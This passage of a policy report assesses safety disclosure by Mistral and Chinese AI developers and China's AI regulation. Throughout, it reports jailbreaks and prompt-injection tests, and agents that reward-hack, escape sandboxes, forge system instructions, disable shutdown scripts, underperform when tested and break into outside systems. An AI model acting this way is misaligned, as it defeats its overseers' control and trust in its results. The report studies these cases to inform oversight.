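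If Large 4 does have systemic risk, Mistral should have a framework and should have given it to the AI Office. The public might not see it, because the code requires a published summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The lack of a public framework could mean that Mistral is complying without publishing, that it thinks the duties don't apply, or that it is breaking the rules. None of these explanations would excuse Mistral for missing the Seoul deadline.

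Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to find out which is true. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can ask for documents without announcing it, so it may have asked Mistral for some even if no request has been reported.

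### What Mistral has disclosed about Large 4

Mistral has said more about safety since the Index came out, at least on hacking. It opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and held back the weights until 29 October. In between, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state bodies attacked the model to look for weaknesses. They used a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. Testing such a version is good practice because it gives a better idea of what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards.

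Before the tests were finished, Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of October, which makes the tests less reassuring. The company may have had good reasons to be confident, but a fixed date puts pressure on everyone to find nothing that would change it. Readers also can't judge the tests without knowing what the partners found and what Mistral changed.

Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyber attacks, which it says is the highest rate measured for an open model. It concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. The 96.6% figure is the company's own and applies to the model as released, though the licence lets anyone retrain it.

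These disclosures are better than the "Not Mentioned" entries that filled Mistral's column in the Index. However, news.at's account of the model's documents has no similar result for biological weapons and no mention of a safety framework.

### Does a developer behind the leaders need less safety work?

Mistral could argue that this matters less for a company that trails its competitors. If the most capable models have been on sale for months without helping anyone cause a catastrophe, a weaker one probably won't either. A small company also has less money for tests, and heavy requirements could leave the market to the largest companies, as Mensch fears. The code of practice partly reflects this argument by letting a developer do without outside evaluators if it can show that its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process.

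The argument is weaker for open models, because the risk depends on how much help an attacker can get. In Artificial Analysis results reported by Tom's Hardware, the strongest closed models refused many hacking tasks.

| Model | Reproducing and fixing a real security flaw | DeepsecBench, another security test | Overall cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open) | 79% | 26% | 56 |
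| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 82% | 16% | 50 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash (open) | 74% | 20% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 0% | 37% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 1% | 27% | 29 |

Astra and Opus scored almost nothing on the first test because they refused tasks. They did better than Large 4 on the second, so they are probably more capable at hacking. But an attacker who can't get past their refusals might still prefer Large 4.

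Mistral presents this willingness as an advantage. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and a closed model that refuses may delay them during an attack, while criminals get round the refusals anyway. This is a strong argument for giving defenders a capable model. But it also means Mistral's model can do something attackers need, so its lag in general ability doesn't justify skipping the hacking tests.

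Mistral could answer, as Meta can, that attackers already have strong Chinese models. Someone who wanted an open model for hacking already had MiMo, so Large 4 may have added very little danger. To make the same argument about biology, Mistral would have to test Large 4 and show that it is no more helpful than MiMo.

Mensch has undercut the idea that Mistral is too far behind to be dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and Mensch told the French inquiry that Mistral's models, or Chinese ones, could find the same flaws. He may have meant that they could if pointed at the right code, which is much easier than finding flaws unaided. If he meant more than that, the hacking abilities of Mistral's models need the same scrutiny as those of Mythos.

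A trailing developer can reasonably do less than the leaders because it can reuse existing tests and much of the paperwork. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a free template, based mainly on the European code, that any company may copy. Mistral could fill it in, run established tests for biology and loss of control, and publish the results for a small fraction of the cost of training Large 4.

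Mistral should probably build a safety process soon, because it doesn't intend to stay behind. It says that Large 4 shows "no signs of saturation" and that it expects large and rapid improvements within weeks and months. If Mistral waits until it has caught up, it will have to build the process while deciding whether to release its most dangerous model.

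## DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a review of how often Chinese AI developers report safety results. It covered 857 models that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express reported that SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for only 31 of the models (3.6%), and that only nine (1.1%) had one by launch day. The review doesn't show how many models the companies tested without publishing the results.

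### What the 3.6% figure counts

To qualify, a company had to publish a specific result about a named model, such as how often it produced harmful text, refused dangerous requests or was jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its rules). A statement that the company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe was not enough. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases. The remaining 13 fall into neither group, and the press reports don't explain why.

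Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and did not apply a result for one model to its other sizes or versions. This rule is defensible because a smaller or later version can behave differently.

The rule also lowers the percentage. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, releases a model in eight sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest, which is the most dangerous. Halden would score 12.5%, while a competitor with a single model and one weak test would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies by their percentages, because the companies name and divide their models differently.

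The totals don't show how many model families had a result. If the 857 releases belonged to about 90 families, and each of the 31 results came from a different family, about a third of the families would have been covered. If the results were for different sizes of the same three or four models, the share would still be about 4%. China's official registry of AI models counts much more broadly, with one entry each for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi regardless of version, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*. The starting date also matters, because some of the 857 models came out more than two years before any developer had published a safety framework.

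SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish system cards for some of their major models, but American companies release minor versions too, and their percentages might also be poor if counted the same way. There is probably a gap between the two countries' leading developers, but this count doesn't measure how large it is.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests for cyber attack, biology and loss of control. This is more worrying than the previous finding because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts versions, and one thorough report on a single flagship model would have disproved it.

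### What DeepSeek publishes

DeepSeek received an F in the AI Safety Index, the lowest grade of the three Chinese companies in it. Its parent is High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had experimented with other technologies, including self-driving cars. According to China Media Project's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said he decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022. The Future of Life Institute now describes DeepSeek as investing in research towards superintelligence.

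Both companies are private, so outsiders can't easily find out what DeepSeek spends on computing power or safety. It may well have less computing power than it wants. Nearly every AI researcher whom Lawfare writers met on a visit to China said their company lacked advanced chips, which American export controls restrict.

DeepSeek says in a public document about how it trains its models that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal systems for managing risk. It trains its models on specialised data to bring them closer to human values, and uses automated filters and human reviewers to deal with problems in the data. It advises people who run its agents to limit their permissions and require human approval for important actions, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. The advice is sensible, but none of these statements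 is a test result that readers could check against a particular model.

DeepSeek's technical papers are more informative and sometimes unflattering. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure from them showing that jailbreaks succeed up to three times as often on DeepSeek's model as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek says a "risk control system" solves the problem, but such a system probably doesn't cover downloaded copies of the model.

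The company has also been unusually open about agents that misbehave during training. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* compared what Chinese developers had disclosed about such misbehaviour in 2026. Most of the cases involved reward hacking. Developers usually train agents in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other computers.

| Developer | What it has disclosed about its agents |
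|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A model reached the code-sharing site GitHub after other routes had been closed to it, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems |
| Z.ai | Agents used the network access they had to look for answers outside the test |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 tried to leave its sandbox to find answers; the researchers didn't measure whether it succeeded |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems; nothing about leaving the sandbox to find answers |
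| MiniMax | Reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots; nothing about leaving the sandbox |

None of these companies has reported an agent breaking out of a properly configured sandbox or attacking another organisation, and Colville knew of no outside tester who had shown one of their agents doing either. DeepSeek's account is still the most detailed of the five, so its F in the Index is a poor guide to how candid its researchers are. They may, however, have published some of that account after the Index stopped collecting evidence in June.

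The Index has other reasons for the grade. DeepSeek has no published safety framework, and its score fell by 0.55 points between December and July, more than any other company's. Its models also did badly on safety benchmarks. Based on the letter grades, about two-fifths of the gap between DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud comes from the current-harms domain, which relies more on the models' behaviour than on company documents.

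### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested whether malicious instructions could divert AI agents from their users' tasks. Agents running on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. The American government has an interest in making a Chinese competitor look bad, but other testers have also found DeepSeek's safeguards weak.

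Media researchers at the China Media Project used a simple jailbreak to get accurate instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and several explosives from DeepSeek-R1 in about five minutes. A trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier worked on Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, while OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one of the prompts. The test was informal, the models are now old, and the researchers don't describe having chemists or biologists check the answers.

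More recent tests had similar results. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, Britain's AI Security Institute found that a user could get past DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking just by asking again. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that an attacker could use the same text to get many kinds of harmful answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

These tests measure how easily somebody can get past a refusal, not whether the model knows enough to help with a weapon. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory examined models' ability to help with weapons in an assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models. The newsletter Import AI reported that the researchers found some non-trivial risk of help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, along with early signs of deception and self-replication. Models trained to reason at length were generally more capable and therefore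 less safe. The sample included DeepSeek, Qwen, Claude, Gemini and GPT models, so the findings were not specific to China.

DeepSeek may have improved since then. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, tested version 4.1 and found that it matched or came close to the leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. But the model sometimes put finishing a task ahead of its operators' restrictions. Fangcun's chief executive said the whole industry has this problem, not just DeepSeek. He may be right, but he presumably also wants Chinese developers as customers.

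### Alibaba and Z.ai

Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each received a D- in the Index, but reviewers praised them for different things. Alibaba did better than expected on safety benchmarks and disclosed more than similar companies about its models' tendency to pursue goals they shouldn't. It has safety staff both in the team that builds the Qwen models and in the company's security department. Reviewers also thought the company responded properly when one of its agents acted without permission.

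Alibaba's researchers have also been frank about the limits of their methods. In a June paper on rewarding coding agents, the Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is an "inevitable consequence" of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal, not a bug that can be patched. In September Alibaba compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox. The result is less convincing because Alibaba competes with Z.ai, though Alibaba admitted that its own model had also made such attempts.

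Reviewers called Z.ai more transparent than the other two Chinese companies, and credited it with some safety research built into its products, some ability to respond to incidents and some protection against threats from models it uses internally. Z.ai received an F for governance and Alibaba a D-, even though reviewers cited documented retaliation by Alibaba against an employee who had reported a sexual assault and knew of no such case at Z.ai. Neither company has published a whistleblowing policy.

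The best evidence of restraint at Z.ai came after the Index, when the company announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for a time because of the risk of cyber attack. Z.ai presented the model as a help to defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

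An open-weight developer risks losing customers through a delay like this, because they can download a competitor's model instead. The delay suggests that somebody at Z.ai was able to slow a release for safety reasons, or that the government asked for it. Z.ai has not published a framework that would let outsiders predict what it will do next time, although it promised one at Seoul. The need for one is growing, because Z.ai's Tang Jie has said the company aims to build superintelligence and AI that improves itself.

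### Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent

The AI Safety Index doesn't grade Moonshot, ByteDance or Tencent, though all three can compete with some of the companies it does grade. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, according to AKE's *China* (2026). Lawfare reported that a joint American and British evaluation put it about six months behind the American leaders. These results make it hard for Moonshot to argue that its models are too weak to matter.

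Moonshot has said publicly that Kimi K3 crashed its systems because increasingly capable agents "explore more aggressively". It didn't say whether the agents also left their sandboxes to look for answers. When Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested the model in August in a badly configured sandbox that allowed access to a list of websites, the model went straight to GitHub. Moonshot also began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons, according to Mint. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) noted that Moonshot had taken steps by late October to curb Kimi's use in cyber attacks. These responses show that the company reacts to problems, but they don't show whether it looks for them before release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's poor result on Gray Swan's prompt-injection test in December suggests that some of its safeguards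 remained weak.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, can easily afford to do better on safety. Its cloud business had 37.5% of the Chinese market for access to AI models in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025). In October 2026 its research division, Seed, announced a department for safety and alignment (making a model follow people's intentions and safety rules). Yan Lin will run it and report directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. The department will absorb the existing Responsible AI team and some of the staff who work on chat models, and its work will include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*.

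Chinese laboratories had mostly left safety work to their companies' general compliance systems, and ByteDance's Seed is the first of the leading ones to set up a separate department, according to UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控*. Safety staff who report to the head of research have a better chance of influencing a model while it is still in training. ByteDance is recruiting ten researchers for the department and says they will have computing power comparable to that of the teams building its leading models, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Outsiders can't confirm that safety researchers have comparable computing power even at most of the better-rated American companies. The department is too new to judge by its results, but a published set of dangerous-capability tests for ByteDance's next major model would be a good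 first result.

Much less is known about Tencent. It has an AI safety framework that covers data, algorithms and operations, according to Mint, but the framework may not cover dangers such as biological weapons. Tencent was one of nine companies that, by SemiAnalysis's count, had not published tests of a leading text model for all three of the main catastrophic dangers by September. It may have run some of these tests privately.

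### The industry's own promises

In December 2024 several Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments similar to those companies elsewhere had made. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank with government ties, organised the commitments. Companies renewed them in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on preventing severe risks. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round.

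DeepSeek may have objected to the new text, or may just not have got round to signing it. Its absence matters less because no Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, as AI Frontiers noted. Thirteen Chinese companies have also signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

It is unclear who would notice if a company broke these promises. The companies renewed the 2025 commitments under the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. At the time of writing, the association didn't appear to have been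 set up to test models.

### Answering to a regulator

Chinese developers can reasonably defend their silence by saying that they answer to the state. American companies can write their own safety policies and weaken them later, as several have done with their pause commitments. In China, the government imposes many of the safeguards, and a company can't drop a legal duty because a competitor has launched a better model. A developer that has satisfied officials may see little point in proving itself again to foreign reviewers. Computing power is also scarce, and every large test uses capacity that could go to training.

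The state can also make it harder for a willing company to publish. Z.ai published a list of security flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said all of them were already known. It later took the list down and said future findings would appear in state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as a sign that disclosure depends on the government even when a laboratory wants to share information. A Chinese developer's silence is therefore weaker evidence that it neglects safety than a Californian developer's would be.

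Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute argued that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for controlling highly advanced AI. The institute gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai identically worded recommendations to stop deferring to regulation and do "proactive safety research". This is a little unfair to Z.ai, because the institute praises it in the same table for "proactive safety research built into products".

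Whether it is enough for developers to defer to the regulator depends on what the regulator checks. The Future of Life Institute and SemiAnalysis both found a gap in China's binding rules, which mainly cover AI applications and their effects on users. The latest national framework warns of models that deceive their testers or gain access without permission, but it imposes no mandatory duties based on what a model can do. According to the China Media Project, a substantial part of the official safety tests concerns safety as the Communist Party defines it.

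The reviewers are therefore right about catastrophic risk, at least for companies that do no more than the law requires. Such a company will not run a biology test unless officials ask for one. The developers' defence is stronger for everyday harms and banned content, which officials do check.

Under rules from 2025, Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but they don't have to tell the public. American federal law doesn't generally require public disclosure either. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the public first learned of it from Hugging Face. In China, the victim as well as the developer might tell only the authorities. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress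 is the problem. The same programme considers how the Chinese government might respond to a major incident, and the government's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information about what happened.

### What a search in Chinese adds

Foreign reviewers could be missing a lot of evidence about Chinese developers' safety work. Chinese sources are scattered across company pages, government filings and technical standards, and the China AI Bulletin warns that people outside China often work from incomplete or outdated information. News of ByteDance's safety department, for example, came out through an internal email that Chinese media reported, so an English-language search for safety staff could have found nothing, depending on the day.

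Chinese organisations also test models for safety. CAICT released its first safety evaluations in April 2024, and the benchmarking group SuperCLUE had published its own safety test in September 2023, according to ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese writing about AI. CAICT invited companies to register models for another round in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, reviewed Chinese research papers and found more attention to dangers such as power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse than in earlier work, which had concentrated on bias and offensive content.

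This evidence makes the Chinese industry look more active, but doesn't make its products look much safer. Concordia AI, whose staff can read the Chinese documents, reports in *AI Safety in China #24* that most of the coding models CAICT tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyber attack. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring of leading models that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold.

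Some foreign test results are also more favourable than the Index. Holistic AI, a company that tests AI systems, found that one Chinese model matched or beat Claude and GPT models on safety, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. The choice of test may explain some of this, but the result is a reason not to assume a model is unsafe because it is Chinese.

Language is therefore unlikely to explain the missing frameworks and test results. These companies want customers abroad, and a developer that had published a biology test in Chinese could have sent it to the Future of Life Institute when it received the survey. One of the Index's seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. In September he told Communist Party officials, in a newspaper published under the Central Party School, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is guaranteed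 to be controllable. His presence on the panel doesn't mean it saw every relevant document, but it makes ignorance of China a poor explanation for the grades.

A shortage of independent critics inside China probably matters more. Independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, partly because charity rules make independent groups hard to fund. Most of the people who could examine DeepSeek or Moonshot closely therefore work for the state, for a developer or for a company that sells safety services. Graduates who want to do independent safety work full-time are still expected to find a "real" job.

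## China's state AI programme

Chinese developers often defend their silence about safety by saying that they answer to the state, which is also one of the industry's main backers. The state funds laboratories, computing centres and military research, and urges every other industry to adopt AI.

### What the state pays for

China's basic plan dates from July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that tracks Chinese AI rules, lists the plan as non-mandatory guidance.

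More recent national plans are mostly about adoption. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" policy, which CAICT, the government-linked think tank, described in January 2026 as promoting the use of AI throughout society. The policy calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In June 2026 the industry ministry published a 2026–2028 plan for AI in telecommunications, according to a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. A factory that uses a small vision model to find faulty welds would count as a success under plans like these, even if China never built a leading general-purpose model.

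Some state money goes to general-purpose AI. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trains its own large models and tests those of other developers. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with government backing, aims to build general AI, though its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that large language models are the way to do it.

Computing projects are harder to classify. China's largest computing cluster for scientific AI came into use in April 2026, according to *网信产业动态周报*, a weekly digest from a national engineering centre. Its stated purpose is science, but chips that can train a weather-forecasting model can often train a chatbot too.

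No reliable total exists for Chinese state spending on AI. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Acharya and Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated with low to moderate confidence that the government spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018, and with more confidence that it did not spend tens of billions. In 2025, Bank of America analysts forecast up to $56 billion of government capital spending on AI that year. Most of the gap is probably because the first estimate covers research and the second covers capital spending such as data centres, which cost much more than research grants. Seven years of growth explain some of the rest.

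Even the $56 billion is only about two-fifths of what Meta alone plans to invest in 2026. But some state support would not appear in a spending total. In June 2026, for example, China's securities regulator made it easier for developers of large models to sell shares before they earn a profit, which costs the government almost nothing. Announced sums can also overstate yearly spending. The state set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in January 2025, but a fund like this invests its money over many years. None of these figures shows how much goes to safety.

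### Is artificial general intelligence a national goal?

American arguments about slowing AI development often depend on what Beijing is trying to build. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

People who think Beijing is pursuing AGI point to the 2017 plan, the Beijing institute, and an April 2023 meeting at which the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. The Politburo didn't say which it meant, and ChatGPT had been released just five months earlier.

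The case against relies more on what the state has done. The state's most detailed targets are for AI adoption. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for an American congressional commission, describes China as having gone "all in" on open-source AI despite severe limits on computing power. A government that expected the first AGI to decide the balance of power would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two projects and stop companies from giving their best models to American competitors.

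Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that outsiders often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and resources for useful capabilities. This is a good reason for caution about the evidence for a national AGI project. For example, a city government that opens an "AGI park" may mainly want to attract companies. But a secret project would leave little public trace, and policy could change quickly if leaders came to think AGI was close.

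Judging by the public record, the state funds some research aimed at AGI and lets companies pursue it, but its main national effort is to spread AI through the economy. This is only slightly reassuring about safety, because Z.ai says it wants to build superintelligence and can try to do so without Beijing making that a national goal.

### The rules on public services

In 2021 and 2022, China became the first country to put detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI, according to Sheehan (2024), who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It tends to regulate one use at a time, which The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls "small-incision" lawmaking. Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026.

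The most important rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures of July 2023. Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that these are fairly abstract, so developers rely on a technical standard to learn what regulators expect. Under the version issued in 2024, a developer compiles one bank of questions that its model should refuse and another of questions that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. The second requirement prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing every question.

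Sheehan recalled in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators finished these rules and worked through the first approvals. Approval has since become more like registration, but developers must still run and submit a battery of tests. He said the overwhelming majority of the work concerns content, especially political content.

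Halden, an invented company, could pass all these content tests without checking whether its model can help with dangerous biology. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, so they wouldn't apply if Halden used a new model only internally. Yet a model that writes code on its developer's own computers may have better opportunities to escape control than one that answers customers' questions.

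The tests have other gaps. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed routine professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). This is useful evidence because officials have little reason to exaggerate their own system's weaknesses.

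### What the September 2026 framework says about dangerous models

China's clearest official account of catastrophic risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The first edition, in 2024, said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second, in 2025, warned that such behaviour could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

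In the 2026 edition, TC260 treats some of these dangers as behaviour that models have begun to show. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Citing industry reports, it describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

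TC260 is also fairly frank about the risks of open models, although China's industry depends on them. It says people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy. It criticises closed models as well, because their developers set the safety rules alone and outsiders struggle to check them.

According to an opinion column in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, the TC260 document covers ideological security, cultural diversity and carbon targets as well as catastrophic risks, and treats foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. The chip shortage is a problem for Chinese companies, but calling it a safety risk uses the term very loosely.

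Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law in Beijing, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework "is not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise products. TC260 describes promoting innovation as the "first priority" of AI governance, although it says development and safety deserve equal weight.

### The missing duty

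The main limit of this system is that no binding duty depends on what a model can do, a gap that SemiAnalysis identified and The Indian Express reported.

| Measure | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Services offered to the public, especially their content |
| Rules on human-like AI services, July 2026 | Binding | Companion chatbots and similar services |
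| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Policy document | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents |
| Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Voluntary | Risks of all kinds, including deception and loss of control |
| Standard on agent safety | In drafting, mandatory once in force | Basic safety requirements for agent applications |
| AI Law | In preparation | Not settled |

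TC260 recommends grading risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. But a company can legally skip the grading, or release a model it has found to be extremely dangerous, as long as the service meets the binding rules.

The May 2026 policy looks more demanding, since The Standard says it requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping misbehaving agents. But lawyers writing on Mondaq describe it as a policy document, which suggests a regulator would need another rule to punish a company for ignoring it.

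China may close some of this gap. *网信产业动态周报* reported that the country's standards authority approved work on the mandatory standard in July and that the national planning agency promised to speed up the AI Law. The standard's title refers to the "application" of agents, so it may also regulate products more than the models inside them. The AI Law could take a long time. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, on the framework's 2025 edition, argued that the CAC keeps its influence by updating the framework yearly while new binding law comes slowly.

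### State-linked safety bodies

China has no single equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, since the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents the country abroad. The association's leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Singer and colleagues found the association's claim of government support credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government.

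These people take catastrophic risk seriously. In April 2026, Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement in London on AI cyber attacks and the misuse of biology. They warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill could gain some of a state's hacking abilities, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Such statements can influence ministers, but they don't require developers to run tests.

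CAICT is closer to a testing body. ITHome reported that in July 2025 it promised to help implement the industry's voluntary safety commitments through disclosure and testing. Its evaluations and the Shanghai laboratory's research have found weaknesses in Chinese models. Neither body appears to have a published power to stop a release, so a company with a bad result may risk only embarrassment and perhaps a call from a regulator.

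### Military AI

These civilian rules don't show how carefully the People's Liberation Army (PLA) handles AI. The Interim Measures don't cover models the PLA uses internally, and a military laboratory has good reasons not to publish a system card.

Chinese military units and state defence companies publish some of their contracts, so procurement notices are one way to study the state's AI programme. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of CSET examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020. Much of the buying was for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, and maintenance and logistics. They estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

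A notice can show what a unit wanted, when it wanted it and sometimes who won the contract, but not whether the product worked or whether officers trust it. Public notices also leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most sensitive weapons. The estimate also predates ChatGPT. If the army were training a large general-purpose model today, it might do so under a secret contract or on a civilian company's computers, and a search of public notices could miss both.

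Research papers are also weak evidence of what the Chinese military uses or plans to use. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the PLA had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models into ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool. The paper showed that Chinese military researchers were able and willing to use an American open-weight model, but not that any unit had adopted the tool. Scientists also publish to get promoted, so a paper about swarms of attack drones may reflect one professor's interests more than the general staff's plans.

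The best-known public commitment on safety is the November 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't verify this, and it doesn't cover conventional weapons, cyber attacks or the systems that advise commanders. Almost everything needed to judge the PLA's safety work is secret, including test results, accidents and rules on when an officer may overrule a machine. We can infer even less from the PLA's silence than from a company's, because an army gains nothing commercially by advertising careful work.

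### Does China neglect catastrophic risk or regulate it more?

Critics who say China neglects catastrophic risk point to the missing duties and to how its models behave. China Media Project's staff got weapon-making instructions from DeepSeek in minutes, and in *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* it asks why a country so devoted to regulating AI trails on such a basic problem. This is most likely because regulators have mainly tested for other things. Critics can also cite The Standard's report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, which weakens the claim that Chinese agents haven't been caught doing this.

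They also point out that Beijing has rejected a coordinated slowdown. According to Trivium China, China Daily dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "self-serving bid for profit". But Washington rejected a slowdown too, and a government that opposes a pause can still want strict tests.

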